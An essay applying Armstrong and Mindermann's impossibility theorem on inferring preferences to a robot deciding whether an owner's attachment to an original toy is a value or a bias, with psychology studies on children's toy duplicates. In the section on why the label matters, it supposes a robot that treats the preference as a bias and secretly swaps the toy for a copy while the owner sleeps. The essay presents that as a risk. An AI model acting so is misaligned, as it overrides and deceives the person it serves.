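# Why Observed Behavior Cannot Separate Essentialist Bias from Essentialist Value

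## Preferences for originals and three ways to read them

Many people prefer an original object to a perfect duplicate, and a machine that acts on their behalf has to decide how to treat that preference. Suppose a household robot looks after a stuffed rabbit that a woman has owned since childhood, and a seam splits. The robot can sew up the rabbit for a small fee or replace it for free with an exact new copy. The copy matches the rabbit as it would be after the repair, down to the flattened fur and the smell. The owner always chooses to keep the old rabbit, even when the fee goes up and when another seam splits the next year.

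The robot could go on sewing the rabbit, but it will also meet cases where she has left no instruction, such as a chipped mug, or family photographs that would last longer as fresh prints. Whether it should treat those like the rabbit depends on why she refused the copy. She may care about this rabbit's past and want the object that has it, or she may want a soft, familiar toy and keep having the old one mended because of a difference that does not exist.

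The *original* is the particular object with the history in question, here the rabbit she slept with as a child. A *duplicate* is a different object with the same observable and physical qualities. An *essentialist preference* is a preference for an original over its duplicate that depends on the original's history or supposed hidden nature, not on its observable qualities.

A duplicate in this strict sense is partly a thought experiment, since any copy a workshop could make would differ from the original somewhere, and a person who turned it down might have noticed the difference. An exact match rules out that explanation, along with some ordinary reasons for liking an object. The psychologist Susan Gelman (2013) notes in *Artifacts and Essentialism* that a child may like an attachment object for its color or texture, or because it was a birthday gift and reminds the child of the day. Color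 and texture cannot explain the owner's choice, since the duplicate has them too. The birthday might explain it, because only the original was there, but a duplicate would remind her of the day just as vividly, and the robot does not know which of these facts matters to her.

### What "essentialist" means

*Psychological essentialism* is the tendency to treat things as having a hidden nature that makes them what they are. Gelman describes it as an intuitive folk belief that certain categories have a non-obvious inner "essence" that causes their observable features. *Illusory Essences*, a critique of such thinking among psychologists, divides it into the belief that people discover certain categories rather than create them and the belief that an internal essence causes a thing to belong to its category.

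Both definitions concern categories, but the rabbit is an individual. Gelman extends the idea to individuals by arguing that people's concepts of individual artifacts include their history, which nobody can see by looking at the object. The *Mona Lisa* is authentic because of its provenance, and a tattered blanket may have special value because it was one's own in childhood. She adds that people sometimes think an object's history has causal effects on the object, much as they think an animal's essence produces its traits. Sloman and Malt, in a 2003 article that Gelman cites, deny that people ascribe essences to artifacts at all. The owner's choice is the same whichever side is right about how these concepts work.

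Calling the choice "essentialist" doesn't imply that it is right or wrong, either. Psychological essentialism describes how people represent the world, as *Exposure to Literary Fiction Is Associated With Lower Psychological Essentialism* points out, and differs from the philosophical thesis that things really have essences. According to *Childhood essentialism* (2025), the tendency leads people to look past misleading appearances for hidden structure, a habit that underlies scientific curiosity, but also to treat categories such as "woman" or "Black" as deep facts about what an individual can be.

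"Bias" is a more loaded word, and psychologists use it here. In the opening lines of *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, whose title states the finding, Hood and Bloom (2008) call the adult preference for unique objects a "bias." Hood uses the word again in a *Boston Review* response to an essay by Bloom, to describe how people value a copy less than the original even when they can hardly tell them apart. In psychology, a bias can be just a systematic tendency. An engineer who took the word to mean "error" would be deciding the rabbit's case from the word alone.

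### Three readings of the same choice

On the *value reading*, the person cares about the object's history for its own sake, and the choice serves that concern. The owner knows that the copy is just as soft, but she wants the rabbit that went to the hospital with her when she was six. If this reading is right, the robot should repair the rabbit and take similar care of other things whose past matters to her.

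On the *false-belief reading*, the person cares only about qualities but wrongly believes that the original has one the duplicate lacks. The owner may think the old rabbit is softer, or that years of sleeping beside it left something in the stuffing that can still calm her. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a notice about Hood and Bloom's research, gives a similar explanation, that children may think the toy has a unique property or "essence". But the original does have a unique property, its past, and an owner who believes that this rabbit was with her in the hospital is right. She is mistaken only if she infers from its past that the rabbit now has a quality the duplicate lacks. In that case the robot should show her that the two are alike, and hand over the copy once she is convinced.

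On the *decision-error reading*, the person cares only about the object's qualities and has no false belief, but a habit or reflex steers the choice. The owner knows that the copy is the same and does not mind which one she has, yet she answers "the old one" before thinking. This reflex may come from the endowment effect, a tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. Gelman distinguishes this effect from ordinary attachment, since to demonstrate it an experimenter must rule out other reasons for liking the object and show that ownership alone raises its value. If such a reflex steers her choice, the robot should slow the decision down, or present it in a way that does not trigger the reflex, and then supply the copy.

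The term *bias reading* refers to either of the last two. Both imply that the owner gains nothing from her choice. They call for different remedies, though, because information corrects a false belief but may have no effect on a reflex.

The bias reading matters because the owner has to pay a repair fee. If both options were free and equally quick, an owner who cared only about qualities would lose nothing by keeping the old rabbit, and the robot could leave her mistake alone. Once she gives something up for the original, the robot has to ask what she gets in return. She may well care a little about the past and also overrate the softness, in which case only part of the fee goes toward something she wants.

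### Policy, reward function and planner

The robot is a *preference learner*, a system that infers what a person wants from evidence about them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) provides terms for describing this task.

A person's *policy* is the rule that specifies what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann include even situations in which someone manipulates or coerces the person. The owner's policy therefore covers much more than her past choices, including what she would grab if the house caught fire and how she would answer offers that nobody will ever make her.

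Her policy also covers what she would say. Armstrong and Mindermann do not single out speech, but a rule for everything a person would do includes speaking. If the robot asks why she refuses the copy and she replies that it would not be the same rabbit, her reply is behavior, just as her refusal is. So are her answers to a questionnaire and whatever she would say after a week of reflection. Asking is useful to a robot that knows only part of her policy, but it does not provide a second kind of evidence that lies outside behavior and explains it. A woman who cares about the rabbit's past would give that answer, but so might one who thinks the stuffing has soaked up something comforting, or one who reached for the old toy by reflex and then looked for a reason. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of self-assessment on related grounds: people's judgments of their own values and rationality shift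 with their past experience and even with the order of the questions.

A *reward function* assigns each situation and action a number that represents how much the person wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann use numbers from −1 to 1. On the value reading, keeping the original gets a higher number than accepting the duplicate, even after the fee. On the bias reading, the two rabbits are worth the same, so the fee gives accepting the duplicate the higher number.

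The *planner* is the function that turns a person's reward function (what they want) into a policy (how they act). It contains all the person's rationality, beliefs and biases. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and *π* the policy, then *p*(*R*) = *π*. A pair (*p*, *R*) that produces the observed policy is a *decomposition* of that policy.

Each reading of the rabbit case explains her choice by pairing a reward function with a planner. The value reading puts the rabbit's history in the reward function and can leave the planner fully rational. The false-belief reading leaves the history out of the reward function and puts a mistake about the rabbit's qualities in the planner. The decision-error reading puts a reflex in the planner. In all three, she keeps the old rabbit. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone cannot determine both a person's rationality and their goals.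 They do not discuss originals and duplicates, so applying their framework to the rabbit extends it beyond what they report.

### Inferring wants from choices

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of *revealed preference* in 1938. If a person could have had one thing and took another, we can infer from the choice that she preferred what she took. Suppose the repair fee is 20 dollars. The owner turned down a free copy and paid, so the original must be worth at least 20 dollars more to her than the duplicate. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more elaborate estimate of this kind. Gillingham and colleagues inferred the preferences of Danish car owners from their behavior under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then calculated what the same people would do, and how well off they would be, under other taxes. Such inferences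 assume that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumption as an often workable approximation, but they warn that a person who fails to reach a goal within her reach did not necessarily want to fail. The 20 dollars therefore measures the strength of whatever moved the owner, and it measures the worth of the rabbit's history to her only if she chose rationally and had her facts right.

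*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the counterpart in computer science. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, and a system learns by trial and error which behavior earns the most of it. The reward is easy to write down for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody knows how to write one down for cleaning a table, let alone for looking after someone's belongings. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore infers an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behavior, as Arora and Doshi (2018) define it in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and assumed that the observed behavior was optimal. They thought a machine could use it to learn a skill from an expert, and a scientist could use it to find out what reward a natural system is maximizing.

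In outline, the program tries a candidate reward function, predicts how someone who pursued that reward well would behave, compares the prediction with the recorded behavior, and adjusts the candidate until the two match as closely as possible. The largest real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. But if drivers avoid a hilly road because they wrongly think it is slow, a program that models them as well informed may infer that they dislike hills.

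A robot could imitate the owner without learning her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann list the usual reasons for learning one: the machine may have to outperform the person, work in a new environment, or be interpretable. The chipped mug is a new environment in a small way. Imitation gives the robot little guidance there, but a reward function that includes "she cares where things have been" would cover the case, if she does care.

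### Why the label matters

A robot helper serves a value but may correct a bias, so how it treats the owner depends on which label it gives the preference. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot that best serves a person's preferences should not blindly obey her when she is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such a robot would take control away from her, which they call the darker side of the argument. They concede that their formalism does not yet capture ideas like mental integrity or self-determination, which many people would want to invoke here.

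One of the two possible mistakes is easier to detect than the other. If the owner has a bias and the robot treats it as a value, she pays repair fees for years, but the waste at least appears on a bill. If she values the rabbit's history and the robot treats her preference as a bias, it might swap the rabbit for the duplicate while she sleeps. She would never notice or complain, because the two match in every quality. She would go on behaving like a contented owner, even though she had lost what she was paying to keep.

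She may object even when the robot has labeled her preference correctly. A woman who kept the rabbit out of habit may not want a machine to break her habits for her. One who treasures its past may be annoyed by a robot that saves every chipped mug on the same principle. Her protest does not reveal which label is right, since it is also part of her policy. When she tells the robot to leave the rabbit alone, she may be defending something she values or acting out of the same habit.

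## The impossibility theorem, applied to an original and its copy

Armstrong and Mindermann start with a learner that is given a person's whole policy and the environment she acts in. In our case, this means the robot can already predict everything the owner would ever do, so watching her longer would add nothing. This removes obstacles such as small samples and noisy records. If a robot with perfect information about her behavior still cannot distinguish a value from a bias, neither can one that has only a few years of repair bills.

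### Compatible pairs

The environment in their model consists of a set of situations, or *states*, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A state can include a record of everything that has happened so far, so a policy that reacts only to the present state can still describe an owner who cares about the past. "Holding the rabbit that went to the hospital" and "holding an exact copy" are then different states, even though the two rabbits look and feel the same, and a reward function can give the two states different numbers.

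Armstrong and Mindermann call any decomposition (*p*, *R*) of the owner's policy *π* a *compatible* pair. Each reading of her choice can supply one, and the paper's first theorem implies that there are a great many more:

For every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

The proof uses a planner *p* that outputs *π*, the owner's actual behavior, whatever reward function it receives. Pairing *p* with any reward function, even one that gives its highest number to burning the rabbit, is therefore compatible with her behavior. The theorem's converse half is that any planner that can produce *π* does so for some reward function. Her behavior thus rules out planners that never output *π*, but no reward functions.

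Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. It still causes trouble for a preference learner, which has to work backward from *π* to *R*. To do that with probabilities, the robot needs to know how likely the owner's behavior would be under each reward function:

P(*π* | *R*) = Σ P(*π* | *R*, *p*) P(*p*), summed over all planners *p*.

The last term, P(*p*), is the probability of each planner before the robot has seen any behavior. The left-hand side can't be computed until someone supplies this term. The authors compare this to David Hume's is-ought problem. Hume argued that we can't conclude what ought to be from facts about what is without a further assumption. Here the facts are the owner's behavior, and the conclusion is which reward function the robot ought to serve.

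### How costly a wrong guess can be

A robot that cannot identify the reward function might hope to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. *Regret* measures how far it falls short. If V(*π*, *R*) is the total reward that a policy *π* can expect under *R*, and V*(*R*) is the total for the best possible policy, then

Reg(*π*, *R*) = V*(*R*) − V(*π*, *R*).

In this formula *π* is the robot's own policy. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on regret from Everitt and colleagues, who in 2017 studied a learner that sees a corrupted version of its reward. Whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

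The factor of one half comes from symmetry. Every reward function *R* has a negative, −*R*, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. The robot's regret under *R* and its regret under −*R* add up to the gap between the best and the worst policy for *R*, so at least one is half that gap or more. Suppose *R* gives 1 for repairing the rabbit and −1 for replacing it. A robot that repairs has a regret of 0 under *R* and 2 under −*R*. A robot that tosses a coin to decide has an expected regret of 1 under each, and no policy has an expected regret below 1 under both.

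The paper's introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal," but the bound establishes only half the maximum. The bound is also a worst case over every reward function, including the one about burning the rabbit. A robot with any good reason to think such reward functions unlikely could expect to do much better, and a preference for simple explanations seems to be such a reason.

### Simplicity and the degenerate pairs

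A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although infinitely many rules fit those four numbers and continue differently. She is using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A *simplicity prior* applies this principle by giving explanations with shorter descriptions a higher initial probability. In the standard version, each additional bit (binary digit) of description halves the probability. Other impossibility results in machine learning usually no longer apply once the learner adopts such a prior.

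Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list can reproduce them.

The authors then construct three pairs that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as an account of a human being. They call such pairs *degenerate*.

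The *indifferent* pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with the planner that outputs *π* whatever the reward. On this account, the owner wants nothing and just follows her rule. A robot that accepted this account would have no reason to prefer mending the rabbit to throwing it away.

The *greedy* pair uses a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to the action the owner would take in each state and 0 to every other action. Under this pair, she is perfectly rational and wants only to do what she does, so if she drops the rabbit in a puddle, she wanted to drop it.

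The *anti-greedy* pair reverses both the planner and the reward function. Its planner always takes the action with the lowest reward, and its reward function gives −1 to whatever she would do, so under this pair she dislikes every action she takes.

According to Proposition 7, these pairs are among the simplest compatible ones. Applying the planner in the shortest compatible pair to its reward function gives *π*. A few more lines of code turn this into a planner that ignores its input and outputs *π*. Pairing that planner with a reward function of zero gives the indifferent pair, which is therefore only a few lines longer than the shortest compatible pair. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs require similarly short additions.

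Proposition 8 also concerns sensible pairs. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then does what *p* would do. If (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the owner's behavior, so is (−*p*, −*R*), because the two flips cancel. The flipped pair takes only slightly longer to describe. So if there is a short description in which the owner loves the rabbit and competently looks after it, there is another of nearly the same length in which she hates the rabbit but consistently acts against her own wishes, and therefore looks after it just as well.

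### Which languages are reasonable

What counts as "a few lines" depends on the programming language. A language could use the single symbol 0 for the sensible account of the owner and take a million symbols for every other pair. A simplicity prior based on that language would pick the sensible account. For any two languages, an object's description lengths differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

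There is no agreed definition of a "reasonable" language, so Armstrong and Mindermann offer a working one. They list the operations their proofs use, such as applying a planner to a reward function, flipping both signs, or turning a policy into a planner that ignores its input. A language is *c-reasonable* if the constructions built from these operations never lengthen a pair by more than *c*. For most ordinary languages, *c* is small. Finding the action with the highest reward, for example, takes a loop, a comparison, and somewhere to store the best action so far. Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small *c* must be for a language to count as reasonable.

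They also try other measures of simplicity. One could count a program's running time as well as its length, which seems to penalize the greedy planner because it has to consult the policy once for every available action. The indifferent pair avoids the penalty because it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's complexity does not exclude the indifferent pair. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could then use the indifferent pair to explain the owner's behavior in half of the situations and the greedy pair to explain it in the other half.

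### The part that is argued and not proved

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs (Conjecture 9). If it were just as simple, a small nudge could be enough to favor it. By "reasonable" they mean that the pair agrees with human judgments about rationality. Their argument for the conjecture is qualitative because they have no formal definition of "reasonable", and they suspect that finding one would already solve most of the problem.

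They first argue that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to imply how strong this anchoring effect is for each product and person, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the owner never errs, and the anti-greedy pair implies that she loses the same amount at every step.

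Second, they argue that the detail reflects choices that her behavior does not settle. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which common intuition conflicts with standard decision theory, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular account of the owner's biases therefore partly reflects the person who wrote it. The authors add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

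These arguments don't rule out that a sensible pair is long and still part of the shortest program for the owner's behavior. If her brain does something close to planning for goals, the shortest way to reproduce what she does may be to write down those goals and that planning. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain the sensible pair to compute *π*, which would make them slightly longer. Similarly, the laws of nature take pages to write down but may still be the shortest account of what happens. The failure to find a recipe so far is some evidence against this possibility but doesn't exclude it. Proposition 8 holds in either case, because flipping the signs adds the same small amount to the program's length however long the pair is.

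### An older ambiguity that more environments can remove

Researchers knew before 2017 that behavior does not determine a reward function. Rawat and Rust count this among the basic problems that economists and computer scientists share. This older problem arises even if the learner knows exactly how the person plans. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best behavior unchanged. These changes are harmless because they also preserve the person's ranking of outcomes.

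A less obvious case involves what mathematicians call a *potential*, a number attached to each state. Suppose a program adds to the owner's reward the potential of the state she enters and subtracts the potential of the state she leaves, with an adjustment if she discounts the future. Along any course of action these changes largely cancel, so she behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, if the environment and the discount rate are fixed, expert behavior identifies the reward function only up to such a potential. Economists typically avoid the problem by fixing one action's reward in each state by convention.

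Changing the environment helps here because the cancellation works only if the program has the right probabilities for which state follows which action, and a new environment changes them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh (2016), who showed that a learner can remove this kind of ambiguity by observing optimal behavior across a rich enough class of environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is different because the planner is also unknown. Observing the owner in another house, with other fees and toys, does not help if both explanations predict the same choices there.

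### Moving the preference from the reward function to the planner

People who disagree about originals are disagreeing over two sensible accounts of the rabbit's owner. In one she cares about the rabbit's past, and in the other she is a normal person with one quirk. Nobody believes the degenerate pairs, in which she wants nothing or hates everything she does, and an engineer could exclude them by hand. The derivation below is this report's own extension of Armstrong and Mindermann's framework.

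Let *R* be a reward function that counts only qualities and costs, such as softness, smell and the repair fee. Let *h* be a bonus that applies when the object is the original. On the value reading, the owner's reward function is *R* + *h*, and some planner *p* turns it into her behavior:

*p*(*R* + *h*) = *π*.

Now define a second planner, *p′*, which adds the bonus to whatever reward function it receives and then does what *p* would do:

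*p′*(*R′*) = *p*(*R′* + *h*), for every reward function *R′*.

Given *R*, the function that ignores history, *p′* outputs *p*(*R* + *h*), which is *π*. The pair (*p′*, *R*) therefore fits everything the owner does. It describes a woman who cares only about qualities but acts as if being the original were worth *h*. If the planner also takes the environment as an input, the same substitution works in each environment, so the two pairs produce the same behavior in every house and at every fee.

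This construction is less extreme than the one in the first theorem, where the planner ignores the reward function altogether. *p′* responds to softness, smell and money exactly as *p* does. If *p* is a believable description of how people plan, *p′* is that description plus one bias of a kind psychologists often discuss.

Adding *h* can push a reward past 1, the top of the permitted range, so *p′* must cut any sum above 1 back to 1 before giving it to *p*. This changes nothing for the owner as long as *R* and *R* + *h* both lie within the range, because *p′* then receives *R* and has nothing to cut. The cut affects only what *p′* would do with reward functions that she does not have.

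The substitution also limits how much the two kinds of description can differ in simplicity. Adding the text of *h* and a short instruction for where to apply it turns the shortest value description into a bias description. Turning the shortest bias description into a value description adds the same length. So the shortest descriptions of the two kinds differ in length by at most about the length of *h* plus a constant.

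That bound does not determine which description is shorter. It may take only a few symbols to add toys to a clause in the owner's reward function about the history of places and people, if she already has one, but if her planner already has a clause about overrating what she owns, it may be shorter to explain her choice about the rabbit there. The difference can matter, because under a simplicity prior ten bits shift the odds by a factor of about a thousand. But a different description language, or a different account of the rest of her mind, could shift the odds as much the other way, so the robot cannot rely on simplicity to tell whether her choice reflects a bias or a value.

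### Stubborn preferences and correctable ones

The planner *p′* represents the false-belief reading and the decision-error reading equally well, because it does not specify whether the extra push came from a belief or a reflex.

In practice, evidence would expose many false beliefs. Suppose the robot gives the owner a laboratory report showing that the two rabbits are alike, and she reads it and hands over the old one. The natural conclusion is that she had been mistaken about its qualities. A value reading can still fit this behavior if *h* drops to zero in every state where she has read such a report. That would be an odd value, since she would stop caring about the rabbit's trip to the hospital once she read a measurement of its softness. Simplicity might also count against this reading, because an ordinary planner already revises its beliefs when it gets new evidence, whereas the disappearing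 bonus needs a special rule.

The harder case is an owner who accepts the report and keeps the rabbit anyway. An ordinary mistake about softness does not explain her choice. The remaining explanations are a value, a reflex, and a belief that no evidence about qualities could change, such as the belief that the stuffing contains something no instrument detects. For this owner, *h* is the same before and after the report, and the two pairs match without a special clause.

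A recent result about training language models has the same structure. Developers often show people two answers from a model, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models each choice as the sum of the real difference in reward, multiplied by how much attention the person pays, and a *default*, a pull toward one answer that is unrelated to its merit, such as a liking for familiar formats. Xing proves that for any candidate reward values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. If the defaults amount to a fixed bonus for each item, the standard method fits the data perfectly and counts the bonus as part of the reward.

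In the rabbit's case, that method would lead us to conclude that she values the original, even if she had only a habit. Xing notes that more choices, a larger model or a prior over rewards cannot by themselves fix the problem. Xing's result differs from the derivation above in allowing for people who choose partly at random, but defaults and rewards remain just as hard to separate.

### What each mistake costs

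For example, suppose the rabbit's qualities are worth 0.5, the same as the duplicate's. The bonus *h* is 0.3, the repair fee is 0.1, and the duplicate is still free.

| | Repair the original | Supply the duplicate | Regret of the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value reading | 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2, if the robot replaces |
| Bias reading | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1, if the robot repairs |

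The owner chooses repair on both readings. On the value reading, repair is worth 0.7 to her and the alternative is worth 0.5, so she chooses correctly. On the bias reading, repair is worth only 0.4, but her planner adds 0.3, so she still compares 0.7 with 0.5 and chooses the worse option.

Raising the fee does not separate the readings. Under both readings, she still repairs at a fee of 0.25 and gives up at 0.35, because each pair puts her limit at exactly 0.3.

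The fee does change the size of the two mistakes. The regret is the bonus minus the fee for replacing a rabbit she values, and the fee for repairing one she keeps out of bias, so the two regrets always add up to the bonus, *h*. When the fee is small, almost all of the risk is in replacing something she values. As the fee approaches 0.3, the larger risk becomes paying for an unnecessary repair. The robot cannot rule out both mistakes, because each action is right on one reading and wrong on the other.

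### Why more observation does not move the odds

Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 60 percent to the value pair and 40 percent to the bias pair. It offers the owner a duplicate, and she refuses. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the old odds by the probability of a refusal under the value pair divided by its probability under the bias pair. Both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay at 60 to 40. They also stay the same after a thousand refusals, and after she agrees to a replacement at a fee of 0.35.

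*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that followed the theorem paper, calls such preferences "prediction-identical" and compares them with a joke theory of physics. In "Angel General Relativity," invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations describe, so no experiment can favor Einstein's theory over the angels. A physicist need not worry about this, because both theories give the same forecasts and an engineer can build the same satellite with either. Preferences are different because a machine can act on them as well as forecast with them. A robot that maximizes *R* + *h* mends the rabbit, while a robot that maximizes *R* replaces it, even though both predict the same behavior from the owner.

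A commenter on the post gives an example with higher stakes. A machine might infer that a man does not really want coffee and drinks it only because he cannot wake up without it. It might equally infer that he really wants heroin and is mistaken to refuse it, since after a dose he would act as if he wanted more. With a suitable model of his irrationality, either story fits everything he does. Most people accept something like the coffee story about somebody they know and find the heroin story appalling, and they reach that view without observing the man any further.

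A finer record of behavior, such as how long the owner hesitates, would still have to be interpreted using an assumption about her. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about how large the difference was, but their response times carried much more, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The analysis worked because the experimenters had set the angles and knew the right answers. Nobody can set the worth of a rabbit's past in the same way. A quick refusal might come from a woman who is sure of what she values or from one who reacts by reflex, so the robot would have to assume which of them answers faster.

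### Objections to the theorem

Simplicity depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can affect which reading of the rabbit is simpler. A language with a short built-in word for "sentimental value" would favor the value reading, and one with a short word for "endowment effect" would favor the bias reading. The theorem doesn't forbid choosing a language because it gives sensible answers about people, but someone who did so would be deciding the rabbit's case by choosing the vocabulary. A language chosen for unrelated reasons, such as convenience for programmers, would also give an answer, but there would be no particular reason to think that answer was right about the owner.

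Two of the three reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 submission to the machine learning conference NeurIPS had substantial doubts. One complained that the paper made strong claims about human behavior without any human participants. This reviewer also thought the ambiguity was well known and that existing methods perform well enough despite it. The lack of participants does not affect the theorem, which is mathematical, but it matters for Conjecture 9, which depends on what human judgments are like. Existing methods may well be good enough for copying an expert's performance at a task, since pairs with identical predictions lead to the same copy. They are less reassuring when a machine uses the inferred reward function to overrule the person.

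Another reviewer objected that the regret bound was already in the paper by Everitt and colleagues and took little work to carry over. The same reviewer also criticized the argument about simplicity. The submitted draft assumed that the information about a person's biases remains complex even when her policy is known, and that this complexity exceeds five times a constant. The draft gave no upper limit for the constant, and a large one would have made the result unimpressive, because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found their defense of the assumption convincing and raised the score, but still urged them to put less weight on the regret bound and more on simplicity. The later version states the claim about complexity as a conjecture. The derivation for originals uses neither the threshold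 nor the conjecture, so these doubts do not affect it. The remaining reviewer praised the work and saw it as a reason to build better models of human irrationality.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) quotes and answers a commenter named Veedrac, who raised a different problem. Veedrac accepted that simplicity cannot separate (*p*, *R*) from (−*p*, −*R*) as mathematical objects, but argued that people are physical. A body and brain that competently pursue a good outcome might be simpler than ones that pursue a bad outcome with perfectly inverted competence, in which case simplicity would favor the ordinary view of people.

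Armstrong replied that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation that no fact about the world makes true. He built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting an object's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People take what Armstrong calls the *preference stance* to find out what someone wants and provide it, and a stance that works well for prediction may work badly for that purpose. He wrote that a machine with every video feed in the world and perfect predictions of human behavior could still conclude that humans are fully rational, and he thought this conclusion would not be wrong.

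The ordinary view feels simpler, he suggested, because evolution has equipped people to understand others by modeling them on themselves. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of thunder, although a machine without human empathy would need far more code to model an angry god than to model electromagnetism. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a related conclusion. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, but the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning views about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

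Veedrac's objection still has some merit, because the theorem is about policies and a brain contains more than a policy. If one woman holds a belief about the rabbit's stuffing and the other doesn't, their brains differ physically even if they behave alike. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of a poker player to concede that how someone reaches a decision might reveal what she wants. Armstrong's reply is strongest on how to interpret these physical differences, since someone still has to decide which state counts as wanting something and which as making a mistake.

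For most questions about other people, we make that judgment through shared empathy, so quickly that we don't notice making it. Almost everyone can tell that the rabbit's owner does not secretly hate her rabbit. Empathy helps much less in deciding whether her attachment to this particular rabbit is a value or a mistake, because people who understand her equally well disagree.

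## Children offered a copy of their own toy

Psychologists have offered children much the same choice that the rabbit's owner faces. Hood and Bloom showed three- to six-year-olds a scientific-looking machine that could supposedly copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped the replicas into it. According to *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* (Gelman and Echelbarger, 2019), the researchers demonstrated the machine with a laboratory toy, then asked each child to choose between an object the child had brought from home and its exact duplicate.

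Some children brought an attachment object, the toy or blanket they took to bed every night. Others had no such object and brought a toy they liked. Almost two-thirds of this comparison group chose the "new" toy, according to Maqio's *A child's attachment to a favourite toy*, perhaps because a toy fresh from a copying machine is exciting. But of the 22 children with an attachment object, four refused to let the machine copy it, 13 wanted the original back, and five took the duplicate. Women's Health Today's *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* (2017) gives the same counts.

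Hood put the refusals at a quarter in the University of Bristol notice, but Gelman and Echelbarger write that most of the attached children would not let the experimenter put their object in the machine. The four refusals among 22 children come to 18 percent, much closer to Hood's figure. The sample is small, but if all 22 children had chosen at random, 17 or more would have favored the original only about once in 120 tries.

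The "new" toy was still the child's own, as the researchers revealed at the end, so a difference in look or smell cannot have put the children off. With a real replacement, such a difference can rarely be ruled out. In the Bristol notice, a girl called Laurel lost a toy mouse and received a knitted copy. She was delighted with the copy but noticed the difference, and she never became as attached to it.

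In a second study, children of about six and a half saw the machine copy a metal object such as a goblet. The researchers told them the object was special, either because it was made of precious metal or because it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. Children thought a silver goblet and its copy were worth the same, but they often valued the Queen's goblet above its copy. They seem to have believed that the machine could copy silver well, so general doubt about its copying does not explain why they valued the copy of the Queen's goblet less.

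### Later experiments

Gelman and Davidson (2016), in *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, did not use the machine. They asked 36 three-year-olds to choose between an old, visibly used toy and a new, more attractive one of the same type. The children preferred the old toy when it was their own. They did not prefer the old one when both toys were unfamiliar, so they had no general taste for worn things. They also chose for the researcher, and did not expect her to share their preference for their old toy. The new toys were not exact duplicates, though, because an old blanket smells and feels different from a new one.

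Ownership can affect preference even when the owner has no history with the object. Gelman, Manczak and Noles (2012), in *The non-obvious basis of ownership*, tested 112 adults and children, some as young as two. An experimenter laid out three toys at a time, identical in some sets, and said which was the participant's and which was the experimenter's. Even two-year-olds tended to prefer the toy they had just received. Other experiments, however, have found that preschoolers do not consistently prefer their own possessions. Children prefer attachment objects more consistently, but these are a small part of what a child owns.

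Some children do not show the preference. Hartley, Fisher and Fletcher (2020), in *Exploring the influence of ownership history on object valuation*, review earlier experiments by Hartley and Fisher in which children received one of three toys at random and could then trade it. Typically developing children seldom traded, while autistic children often swapped for a toy they liked better. The autistic children also valued their own toys no more highly than identical copies they did not own.

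### What each reading has to add

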